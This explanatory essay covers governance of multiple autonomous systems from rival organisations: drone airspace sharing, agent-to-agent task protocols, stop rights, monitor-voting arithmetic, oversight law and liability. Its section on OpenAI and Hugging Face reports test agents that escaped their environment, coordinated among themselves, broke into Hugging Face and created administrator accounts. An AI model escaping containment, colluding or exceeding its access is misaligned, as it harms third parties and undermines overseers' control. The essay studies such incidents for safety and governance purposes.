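Rival delivery drones have no building owner who could install a judge. Their operators use traffic services, sometimes their own, which exchange flight plans under a standard called F3548 from the standards body ASTM. Under the 2021 edition, a drone operator gets a plan accepted in four steps:

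1. Its service describes the flight as blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time.
2. The service asks a shared directory which other services have plans nearby, and requests the details from those services.
3. If a block overlaps with another plan of equal priority, the service normally changes the route or the time.
4. It registers the plan along with codes that prove it has seen the latest version of every plan nearby. If one of those plans has changed in the meantime, the directory rejects the registration and the service has to check again.

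Among flights of equal priority, the first to register keeps the airspace. The directory doesn't set priorities, but a regulator can give emergency flights a higher one. Those flights may then plan through airspace that others have reserved, and the others have to adjust.

Several organisations can run copies of the directory, and the copies have to agree on which plans exist. InterUSS, an open-source version, uses a database that runs the Raft protocol. The drone operators have no common commander, but their shared record relies on leaders that the database's servers elect. Raft doesn't guard against servers that send false information, so the organisations also have to trust one another's copies.

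A service that can't reach the directory can't register new flights, though its existing reservations remain. If a drone strays outside its blocks, its service has to tell the other services nearby. In July 2024 the US aviation regulator, the FAA, announced that it had authorised several drone companies, including Wing and Zipline, to share airspace near Dallas using such services.

The first-come rule works because there is a lot of sky and a drone can usually wait on the ground. But it gives operators a reason to reserve early and to claim more room than they need. The rule would be useless for the power line, because A's request to cut the line might arrive a second before B's request to keep it powered, and the order of arrival has no bearing on which would save more lives.

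### Handing a task to another company's agent

Agent2Agent, or A2A, is a protocol that lets one software agent give another a task without seeing how it works. Google published it in April 2025 and passed it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Suppose the city's agent needs buses for the evacuation and turns to the agent of a coach company:

1. The city's agent reads the other agent's "card", a description of what it offers, how to reach it and how to log in.
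2. It asks for 20 buses by 18:00. The coach company's agent can reject the request, or accept it and open a task with its own identification number.
3. While working, the coach company's agent reports its progress. It can pause to ask for information, such as how many passengers use wheelchairs, or for further authorisation.
4. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. A task that has ended can't start again, so if the city then wants 25 buses, its agent has to open a new one.

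A broken connection doesn't end the task. The city's agent can reconnect later and ask for the status, and the coach company's agent may have carried on in the meantime.

The city's agent can also request cancellation, but the other agent may answer that the task can no longer be cancelled. Even a successful cancellation may not undo what has already been done. If 12 drivers have already set off, somebody has to call them back, and the city's contract with the coach company determines whether the city owes money.

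The A2A protocol covers the exchange of messages and leaves most questions of authority to the companies. Logging in identifies the city's agent. The coach company then decides under its own policy what that agent may request, and it has to find out separately whether the city authorized its agent to hire 20 buses. A2A also doesn't establish whether the coach company's agent may subcontract the job, or whose request comes first if the fire service wants the same buses. Because neither agent has to reveal its plans or tools, the city may not be able to tell whether "completed" means that the buses have arrived or that the agent has only sent emails.

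Permissions can also change during a task. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that lets its purchasing agent spend $20,000 and then realises it meant $10,000. The company corrects the limit during the negotiations, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes a deal above the new limit. Both agents followed the messages correctly. Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent should confirm its authority again just before committing, and that the marketplace should allow a cooling-off period. Confirming again takes little time, so it would also suit the power line, but a cooling-off period would not.

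### Competing software in the Air Force's uncrewed aircraft

The US Air Force is developing uncrewed combat aircraft to fly with crewed fighters. General Atomics builds one of the first two types, the YFQ-42A, and Anduril builds the other, the YFQ-44A. The Air Force chose other companies to supply the mission software, RTX's Collins Aerospace for the YFQ-42A and Shield AI for the YFQ-44A.

The Air Force owns the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, the specification for connecting mission software to an aircraft. Suppliers keep their own software but have to build it to fit this specification. The Air Force can then replace one supplier's mission software without buying a new aircraft, and no aircraft maker can shut out competitors by keeping the interface secret.

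This gives the Air Force a different kind of power from the right to give orders. A supplier could be replaced if its software performed badly or failed to follow legitimate instructions, so the Air Force has some leverage over suppliers even when it can't follow their software's reasoning. However, replacing software takes far longer than 90 seconds, and a common interface doesn't determine how two aircraft with different software should settle a disagreement in flight. Because the Air Force sets the goals and its people give the orders, it can also set a rule for settling these disagreements.

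### When no organisation governs every agent

In the drone and Air Force cases, power comes from a regulator and a budget, respectively. In their report for Australia's industry department, Reid and colleagues consider what companies can do when nobody has that much power over all the agents. They list precautions and identify who could take each one, but make no policy recommendations to governments.

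Where several companies accept a common framework, Reid and colleagues divide the work between a contract and shared technology. In the contract, the companies would define terms such as "authorise payment", agree on how to resolve disputes, and commit to testing their agents together and reporting incidents to one another. The shared technology would enforce message formats and usage limits and monitor for patterns that no single company can see. Each company would still restrict what its own agents can do and require a person to approve irreversible or very valuable transactions.

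They think voluntary restraint isn't enough when agents draw on the same resource, because a company that holds back loses out to those that don't. In simulations they cite, language-model agents with neutral instructions usually exhausted a shared fishery, pasture or similar resource quickly, although they could have sustained it. They therefore think the framework should enforce quotas or prices. For instance, a grid company could cap how much of a transmission line each trading agent may use. It would control that limit without directing the trading.

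Some of this advice needs adjusting for emergencies. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the thresholds at which automatic limits take effect, so that agents can't exploit them. But in the wildfire, B's software needs the distance from the flames at which C's will cut the power, or it can't clear the road in time. Reid and colleagues also suggest delays between an agent's decision and its effect on a market, to give people time to react. Delays help when hasty action is the main danger, but waiting could be just as dangerous on the evacuation road.

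On the open internet, agents may meet others that haven't agreed to any common rules. Reid and colleagues advise companies to assume that any unfamiliar agent may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first. In one benchmark they cite, based on the party game Werewolf, agents in the deceiving role won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced when competent humans play. In another study, adding one persuasive, hostile agent to a debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

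A company can give its agent a narrow job and few tools, which suits a customer service desk. If the agent needs more freedom, the company can cap what it can spend or commit, and have it deal with other agents only through trusted services that verify who they are. Those services are still immature. Reid and colleagues also point out that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms.

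### Whose agent it is

Almost every arrangement so far, including a vote, depends on knowing which organisation an agent belongs to. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers found more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that could be traced to only about 17,000 human principals. If every agent in such a group had a vote, one person with a thousand agents could outvote hundreds of others. The rule that fewer than a third of the members may be faulty gives no protection if a faulty member can register unlimited copies of itself.

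One remedy is to tie each agent to a verified person or organisation and give votes to those people and organisations instead of the agents. Technical standards for such credentials already exist, but Reid and colleagues note that no widely trusted body issues them to agents. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult, because nobody can reliably notify everyone who might check it. Credentials that expire quickly reduce this problem, but they don't work well for agents that run for months.

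Agents are easier to identify inside an existing network. Mastercard introduced a payment scheme for agents in Australia in January 2026. When an agent buys something with a customer's card, the merchant, the merchant's bank and the customer's bank can each tell that an agent made the purchase. They already belonged to a network with common rules, so they didn't have to build trust from scratch.

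In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST began an initiative on standards for AI agents. That month its cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. The centre proposed a project to test how organisations could identify agents, limit their permissions and trace their actions back to a responsible person. It was considering building on existing login and access standards, such as OAuth, which lets people give one service limited access to their account with another.

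The paper was a proposal for comment, and it focused on agents within an organisation, where the employer can issue and revoke credentials. Agents from companies that don't know each other are the harder case. Even a perfect credential would only prove that an order came from the fire officer. The utility would still have to decide beforehand that C's software should obey it.

### Why suppliers accept a controller

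In a factory that uses VDA 5050, one company usually buys the robots and pays for every delay, whichever robot causes it. So it has little reason to favour one maker's robots over another's, much like the impartial headquarters in the model of Alonso and colleagues. The Air Force is in the same position with its suppliers. The suppliers accept the arrangement because the customer can buy from somebody else.

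They also give up fairly little authority. A fleet control can send a robot down a particular aisle, but VDA 5050 doesn't let it rewrite the robot's navigation software, and the robot rejects orders it can't carry out. This resembles the operational control that nations lend to NATO commanders.

Open-RMF shows that having one site owner isn't always enough for central control. A hospital owns or rents all the robots in its corridors, but Open-RMF's developers still limited the software's control to win over the robot makers. The customer also needs enough bargaining power to insist on a common interface. A car manufacturer that orders hundreds of robots presumably has it, but a hospital that wants five may have to accept what the makers offer.

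In the wildfire, A, B and C have three different customers. The fire service, the city and the utility could act more like one customer by putting the same terms into their contracts. Each company's system would have to accept a short list of orders from the fire officer, give a reason whenever it rejected one, and follow an agreed plan if it lost contact. No company would have to take orders from a competitor. If the three customers couldn't agree on terms, the state could impose them as a condition for connecting to the grid or the traffic signals, much as aviation regulators decide which drone operators may share airspace.

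## Who can stop a shared system

The most valuable order on the fire officer's list may be the order to stop. But people use "stop" for several interventions, which require different powers and leave different things running.

| Intervention | Example in the wildfire | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to take part | Company A keeps its drones on the ground | The other members' plan |
| Vetoing a plan | The city blocks the cut before it happens | The default, a live line |
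| Pausing | The fire officer halts the mapping for five minutes | The drones' flight, with their task and permissions intact |
| Revoking access | The utility withdraws C's permission to open one switch | C's software, with any other permissions it has |
| Isolating a member | A and C stop accepting messages from B | B's control of the signals |
| Taking over | A utility engineer operates the switch remotely | The equipment, under new direction |

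Choosing the wrong one can leave the danger in place. Suppose a fault makes B's software send cars towards the fire. If A and C isolate it, they no longer act on its data, but it still runs the signals. If the city revokes its access to the signals, they keep their last timings until somebody changes them. Only a takeover turns the cars around, and it needs a traffic engineer with a working connection. (Asking another company's agent to cancel a task, as under Agent2Agent, is weaker than any of these.)

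### Stopping without commanding

On many factory machines, anyone nearby may press the emergency stop, including people who are not allowed to operate the machine. Pressing the button requires less knowledge than giving orders, because a person only has to see that something is going wrong, not know what should happen next. The person giving orders is often further from the danger and may be slow to admit that a plan is failing.

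In the wildfire, a police officer on the evacuation road might see that cars are stuck on a junction before the fire officer hears about it. The police officer could have the right to halt the next signal change but no say over how long the lights stay green.

The right to restart a system is separate from the right to stop it. Safety standards for machinery don't allow a machine to restart just because someone has released the emergency stop. If everyone who could stop the drones could also restart them, an impatient pilot might undo a stop before anyone had checked the reason for it. It is safer to let many people stop the system but only the controller restart it. But the controller must be reachable, because a stop that nobody lifts before the decision window closes has the same effect as a veto.

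### Red cards in coalition air operations

In a coalition air campaign, one headquarters assigns targets to aircraft from several countries. Each country can post an officer there, known as the red-card holder, who checks the tasks planned for its aircraft against national law and policy. If a task conflicts with either, the officer plays the red card and that country's aircraft do not take part in it.

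The card doesn't necessarily protect the target, since the commander can give the task to another country's aircraft. It is therefore usually a refusal to take part rather than a veto. It becomes a veto when nobody else can do the job. For example, a country that provides the only refuelling aircraft in range can end a mission by withdrawing them. A country can also have a say over its allies' aircraft if they need its territory, as Britain did over some targets for American bombers flying from British bases in the 2003 Iraq war.

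If A refused to take part in the wildfire response, the group would lose its view of the fire, but C's software could still cut the line on a firefighter's word. If C refused, nobody could cut the line, so C has a veto even if the contract calls it a red card. For C to have only a red card, the utility would need another way to open the switch, such as an engineer with a separate remote control.

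### How many alarms it should take

The members could also give the right to stop to software that monitors them. Suppose there are five monitors. When nothing is wrong, each raises a false alarm in 1% of checks, and when something is wrong, each detects it 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and any one of them can stop the group, the chance of a false stop is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

The group misses a danger only if all five monitors miss it, which happens with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. The table also gives results for stricter rules and for monitors that share half of their errors.

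| Alarms needed | False stops, independent errors | Misses, independent errors | False stops, half of errors shared | Misses, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 4.9% | 0.03% | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| Any two | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| Any three | 0.001% | 5.8% | 0.5% | 11.0% |
| All five | almost none | 67% | 0.5% | 50% |

If errors are independent, requiring two alarms instead of one makes false stops 50 times rarer and still catches more than 99% of dangers. Requiring all five alarms would miss two out of three dangers.

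False stops matter more when the monitors check more often. At one check a minute, the group would stop for no reason about 71 times a day if one alarm could stop it, and about 1.4 times a day if two were needed. People who deal with 71 false stops a day will probably ignore the monitors or switch them off.

The best rule also depends on how likely a danger is. Suppose there is a real one in 1 check out of 1,000. Letting a single monitor stop the group adds 4.8 percentage points of false stops and removes 0.64 points of misses, so it is worthwhile only if a missed danger is at least

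(4.8 × 0.999) ÷ (0.64 × 0.001) ≈ 7,500

times as bad as a false stop. If the chance of danger is one in two, as it might be once flames are close to the line, 7.5 times is enough. The county could therefore require two alarms on an ordinary day and only one during a fire.

Shared errors weaken all of these rules. In the last two columns, each monitor is as accurate as before, but half of its errors come from something that affects all five, such as a sensor they all rely on. One danger in ten sets off no alarm, so no rule based on counting alarms can bring the miss rate below 10%. When any one monitor may stop the system, misses are about 300 times as common as with independent errors. False stops under that rule become rarer, because more of the false alarms coincide. Giving one monitor its own sensor would help more than changing the rule.

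If one alarm is enough to stop the group, a dishonest monitor can stop it at any time. If two are required, a monitor that always raises the alarm can cause a false stop only when an honest monitor also raises a false alarm, but the rate of false stops still rises from 0.1% to 3.9%. A dishonest monitor that never raises the alarm increases the rate of missed stops from 0.7% to 2.7%.

### When stopping is dangerous

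A false stop, which this arithmetic counts as a nuisance, can do harm. Before C's software cuts the line, it might have to switch the fire hydrants' pumps to another line. It disconnects the pumps from the first line and then connects them to the second. If a monitor stops the software between those steps, the hydrants lose pressure. Finishing or reversing the transfer would be better than halting.

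Stopping partway can also be dangerous for aircraft. If one plane is climbing and another descending to avoid a collision, halting both manoeuvres halfway could leave them too close together. Pilots have a formal limit for abandoning a take-off, a speed called V1, which they calculate from the aircraft's weight, runway length and other conditions. Above V1, they normally continue the take-off even if an engine fails, because they might no longer be able to stop before the end of the runway.

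A group needs a similar limit for each action, after which members finish what they started. Toyota does something like this on its assembly lines. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord, but the line usually keeps moving to a fixed point and stops there only if nobody has solved the problem by then.

Each member also needs an agreed safe state that it moves to when somebody stops it or it loses contact, and in which it can wait without making matters worse. The right safe state depends on the machine. Machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power at once, braking and then cutting the power, and braking with the power left on. A robot arm holding a heavy part may need the power left on so that it doesn't drop the part.

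A state that is safe for one machine, such as a driverless car pulling over, can be a hazard when many machines enter it together. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* reports that San Francisco's power outage in December 2025 stranded more than 1,000 Waymo cars. Most moved again after a few minutes, but people had to remove 60 by hand, and calls about stationary cars tied up emergency lines.

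The safe states of different members also have to be compatible. B's software might fall back on its ordinary signal programme, which would stop traffic on the evacuation road at regular intervals to let side streets go. A's drones might fly home through the path of firefighting helicopters. Each company could defend its choice if its system were the only one there. A better set of safe states would have the drones land at agreed sites, B's software keep the evacuation road on green for a few minutes, and C's software finish any transfer it had begun and start no new ones. The companies should test these together, including what happens when all three systems stop at once.

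The power line itself has no safe state, so the county can only choose the less dangerous default for the conditions and tell everyone what it is.

### California's orders to driverless cars

A California law known as AB 1777, in effect since 1 July 2026, lets emergency officials clear driverless cars from an area, whichever company runs them. Officials such as police officers, firefighters and dispatchers can send a company an "emergency geofencing message" telling its cars to leave or avoid a place. According to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, the company must pass the direction to its fleet within two minutes. The message must say how long it will initially last, and officials can extend it.

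*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), explains that cars inside the area must leave and no others may enter. If a company's cars break this rule, the DMV can restrict or suspend the company's permit.

The officials choose the place and the time, and each company works out how its cars will leave. Rival companies don't have to agree, since each receives its own order and answers to the same state. Officials have greater powers over individual cars. Companies must answer an emergency phone line within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must be able to immobilise a car, move it as an official directs or let the official move it. If a car has controls for moving it on the spot, the company must give police and firefighters access to the controls and training in how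 to use them.

These time limits are too long for the power line decision, which must be made within 90 seconds. A company has two minutes just to instruct its fleet, and the cars then need time to drive out of the area. An official may also have to contact several companies. The order would even keep out a driverless car on its way to collect a resident who can't drive.

A right to give orders is also useless if nobody answers. During the December 2025 outage, San Francisco officials couldn't reach Waymo until the mayor phoned personally, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. A Waymo manager later took responsibility for the communication gaps. Jalopnik reports that in another incident, somebody waited 53 minutes on the company's emergency line.

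The outage happened before the 30-second rule took effect, but even a quick answer wouldn't help if a car couldn't move when ordered to leave. CBS News also reports that several robotaxis stalled in traffic lanes after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, some reportedly with empty batteries. Tow trucks took hours to reach them through the congestion.

Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) reports that the state has since added a penalty for companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes. The state can also bar a whole fleet from certain roads. In November 2026 the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo said this followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The DMV can stop Waymo's cars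 without directing any of them, because Waymo needs its permission to operate.

### The EU's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act deals with stopping one system at a time. Article 14, which does not yet apply, covers systems that the act classes as high-risk, including safety components in the management of road traffic and electricity supply. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

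If the wildfire happened in Europe, the rule would probably cover B's and C's software, though it is less clear whether it would cover A's mapping drones. But Article 14 doesn't determine who may stop a group of systems. The city and the utility could each have a trained person with a working stop button, and neither person would have the right to stop the other's system. The two systems' safe states could also conflict. The city and the utility would have to agree separately on one person who may stop both systems, and on how each learns that the other's system has stopped.

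Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it doesn't specify how quickly the overseer must be able to act. An overseer with 30 seconds to act may have little information beyond the system's own display, and could end up approving whatever the software proposes, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

When an AI system is used to identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Either person can therefore block the action by not confirming. Like any unanimity rule, this suits decisions where waiting does little harm.

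### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

A right to stop a shared system is useless until somebody notices a problem and works out whose system is causing it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents for their ability to exploit security flaws when they escaped from their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were in contact with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.) All or nearly all of the agents ran on two OpenAI models. OpenAI both developed and operated the agents, so it didn't need another company's consent to stop them.

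The main dates, mostly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, were:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to a test in which agents are communicating. The staff on call advise that stopping it is not required. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the affected service offline and revokes the agents' credentials. Tests resume two days later. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face. |
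| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion. |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | Another alert reaches OpenAI at 12:03 UTC. Staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face. |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company removed the intruders from its systems, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked credentials, without knowing which model was behind the attack. The company could shut the agents out but couldn't switch them off, because they ran on OpenAI's computers.

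Hugging Face first tried to use other developers' commercial models to analyse the attack records, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used a model that it ran on its own machines.

Identifying the operator took nine days from the start of the break-in and four from the public announcement, and it depended partly on luck. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's investigation had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

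The attack had faded before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later reconstruction by Hugging Face in which the last recovered action was on 13 July, six days before OpenAI began stopping the tests. Wijk and colleagues attribute the drop in activity from 12 July to many agents reaching the end of their runs, and to the attack producing little that was useful for their tasks.

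OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a series of warnings in this period that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders who handle incidents didn't yet realise how significant the agents' communication was.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds, and plans to clarify "decision rights", including who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but the investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover the company's safeguards or its response.

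After OpenAI decided to stop the agents, it still needed time to find everything that was running. On 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, so revoking only credentials issued by people would not have been enough. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family, then found another version and shut that down on 29 July. An operator therefore needs a complete list of its running agents before an emergency, or it can't tell whether a stop order has worked.

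The agents also had ways of stopping one another. Wijk and colleagues found that they used labels such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another's work, though some of this coordination broke down into conflict. These rules served the agents' shared project and did not protect Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues also report that at least one agent refused to take part after describing the activity as malicious in its reasoning, but the others carried on without it.

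If the agents had come from several developers, Hugging Face would have had to find each operator, and each operator could have stopped only its own agents. An emergency phone line like the one California requires would have helped only once Hugging Face knew whom to call. These agents were using other people's credentials, so tracing their accounts would have led to the wrong people.

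## Who answers for harm done by a group of systems

Suppose C's software cuts the power to the evacuation road, the signals go dark and two cars collide. The software is a cause of the crash, because the signals would otherwise have stayed on. The accountable party is the one that has to explain the decision and bear its consequences, which might be the fire officer who approved the cut or the county that set the priorities. The legally liable party is the one a court can order to pay. These may be three different parties, and a party can be liable without being at fault. If the line had stayed live and started a fire, California's courts could have made the utility pay for the burnt property even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

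In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. He rejected blaming the person at the top, who may have known little about the decision, and blaming everyone equally, which ignores how much more some people contributed than others. Thompson would ask whether each person's acts or omissions helped cause the outcome, and whether that person acted in ignorance or under compulsion. In the wildfire, that would mean looking beyond the fire officer to people such as the engineer who decided how long C's software waits for B's.

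### A controller who takes the blame

Supporters of a single controller sometimes argue that everyone would at least know whom to blame. In the wildfire, that would be the fire officer, even if the officer had no time to check A's proposal before approving it.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A person with little real control can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

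In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. US accident investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never predicted her path correctly. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving, and had not designed its own system to alert the safety driver. Prosecutors brought no charges against Uber. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was partly to blame, since the investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But they also criticised how Uber supervised its drivers, and Uber had created a job that was mostly watching a car that seldom needed help.

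Having a controller makes it easier to find somebody to blame, but the blame is fair only if that person had enough information, enough time and a real chance to refuse. The fire officer should have to explain how they used the 30 seconds. The county should have to explain why the officer had only 30 seconds, and company A should answer for its forecast.

### A coach, a bridge and three companies

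Responsibility is harder to assign when no person chose the systems that worked together. Suppose companies X, Y and Z each develop and run their own agent. A tour company asks X's agent to plan a coach trip. X's agent hires Y's route-planning agent, which asks Z's agent about an arched bridge.

| Agent | What it did | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| X's | Gave the coach's height as 3.7 metres, from the maker's data sheet | A roof box adds 0.2 metres |
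| Y's | Added a margin of 0.2 metres and approved the bridge | It didn't check what either figure measured |
| Z's | Gave the clearance as 4.0 metres, at the centre of the arch | Above the coach's lane it is 3.8 metres |

The coach is 3.9 metres high, hits the arch, and several passengers are hurt. Any of the three companies could have prevented the crash. If the stated height had included the roof box, Y's agent would have needed a clearance of 4.1 metres and rejected the route. Y's agent would also have rejected the route if its own margin had been 0.4 metres, or if Z's agent had given the lower clearance.

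Under American product law, the maker of a component part answers for an accident if the part itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial role in building it into a product and that made the product defective. Otherwise, whoever assembled the product answers for a bad combination. Z could argue that its figure was correct and that X or Y misused it. But as Srinivasan points out, the rule assumes that somebody chose the parts in advance, whereas X's agent picked Y's agent during the task. A court would have to decide whether X can be the assembler of a product whose parts it never specified. It arguably can, because X chose to let its agent pick them.

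An employer answers for harm that employees do in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful, but software is not an employee. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that an influential summary of American agency law treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it. X therefore can't disown its agent, but that doesn't make Y's agent X's instrument. Y is more like an independent contractor, and a company that hires a contractor usually answers only for its own carelessness, such as choosing a bad one. Srinivasan adds that this kind of liability requires a principal who authorised the acts. The tour company authorised a search for a route and had never heard of Z.

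The rules on joint liability fit the coach crash best. When several wrongdoers cause a single injury, the victim can traditionally claim the whole sum from any of them, and the one who pays can recover shares from the others. Many American states have limited this rule. The victim must first show that each was at fault, though courts have sometimes eased the burden of proof. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, who couldn't prove whose shot had hit his eye. California's Supreme Court held both responsible unless one could prove that the shot wasn't his. X, Y and Z differ from the hunters because each might show that it had followed normal practice. The passengers may not even find out that Z was involved.

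The companies could also object that nobody could have foreseen this particular combination of errors. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that negligence law generally requires the type of harm to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it came about, which weakens this objection. Anyone who plans routes for coaches can foresee that a wrong height may injure passengers. Z has a better argument, because it may not have known that anyone was using its figures for coaches.

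### When the group voted

Suppose A, B and C decide by majority vote whether to cut the power line, and B's software votes against it. The component-parts rule is of little use here because nobody assembled the group, although a court might treat whoever designed the voting procedure as the assembler. An employer's liability doesn't help much either, because each company answers for its own system but none gave orders to the others.

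Joint liability depends on what the votes caused. If A and C vote for the cut and B votes against, either A or C could have prevented it by switching sides, so each vote was a cause. If all three vote for the cut, no company could have changed the result on its own, so each could argue that its vote made no difference. If that argument succeeded, nobody would be liable for a unanimous mistake. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected it in 1990, in a case where a firm's managers had unanimously decided not to recall a leather spray that was making customers ill. The court held that no manager could escape liability by arguing that the others would have outvoted him.

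Under Delaware company law, directors can be personally liable for an unlawful dividend, but a director who dissented can avoid liability by having the dissent entered in the minutes. By analogy, B's recorded "no" should protect it from liability for the decision to cut. B would still answer for its other conduct, such as giving the group a wrong estimate of the queue or sending more cars towards the junctions after losing the vote.

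One could also argue that B should share the liability because it agreed to be bound by the vote. Business partners generally answer for their firm's debts even when the others outvoted them. But partners also share the profits, and A, B and C don't.

Complete protection for dissenters would give each company a reason to make its system vote against any risky action. If all three did so, the line would stay live until the flames reached it, and each company would defend its vote as prudent. A vote to wait should therefore carry the same responsibility as a vote to cut. The systems can still hide their votes from one another during the ballot, as long as a sealed record shows afterwards how each one voted.

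### What the law already settles

Companies have had little success blaming their software. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides* describes a case in which Air Canada argued that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay.

California has written a similar principle into law. Under AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still dispute that its system caused the harm, or argue that somebody else was at fault. X could therefore argue that Z's figure was misleading, but not that its own agent had acted autonomously. The law leaves it to the courts to divide the damages among X, Y and Z.

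Another California case concerned who acts when an agent uses a website. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. In March 2026 a district court barred it from doing so because Amazon hadn't authorised Perplexity, even if customers had given permission, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). On 4 August the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the court held that, on these facts, the user, not the AI tool, accesses Amazon's site.

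This doesn't mean that users are liable for everything their agents do. The case is about laws against unauthorised access to computers, and McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win. The case also involved one user directing one tool, and it would be hard to justify treating the tour company as the user of Z's agent. The ruling probably does little to protect OpenAI over the agents that broke into Hugging Face, since no customer had directed them. A nonprofit is already suing OpenAI over its agents' conduct, using the same California computer-access law that Amazon relied on.

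The EU's AI Act assigns duties along the supply chain, although those for high-risk systems don't yet apply. A company that puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or gives another system a high-risk purpose takes on a provider's duties. Providers must also have written agreements with their suppliers about the information and technical access the providers need. This requirement works for suppliers that a company chooses in advance, but it doesn't work well for one that an agent finds halfway through a task.

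Compensation in Europe comes from other laws. The revised Product Liability Directive covers AI systems that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets injured people claim from the maker of a product or of a defective component without proving carelessness, and courts can presume a defect if proving one is excessively difficult for technical reasons. That could help the coach passengers a good deal, but not a hotel that lost their booking, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

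In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make operators liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. It would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. If Z's agent broke into a county database to get the bridge's height, the bill could apply to Z, but it's less clear that it would apply to X, which neither built nor ran that agent. The bill wouldn't cover the coach crash or the power line.

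The bill had made little visible progress by 18 November, when Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed it as a proposal. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The new Congress will have Democratic majorities, but Crowell & Moring expect divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

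### Harm without fault

The working group behind IMDA's paper had more than 20 members, mostly lawyers, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. It made no policy recommendations. A majority thought existing contract and negligence law could deal with many cases, although victims would struggle to prove what had gone wrong.

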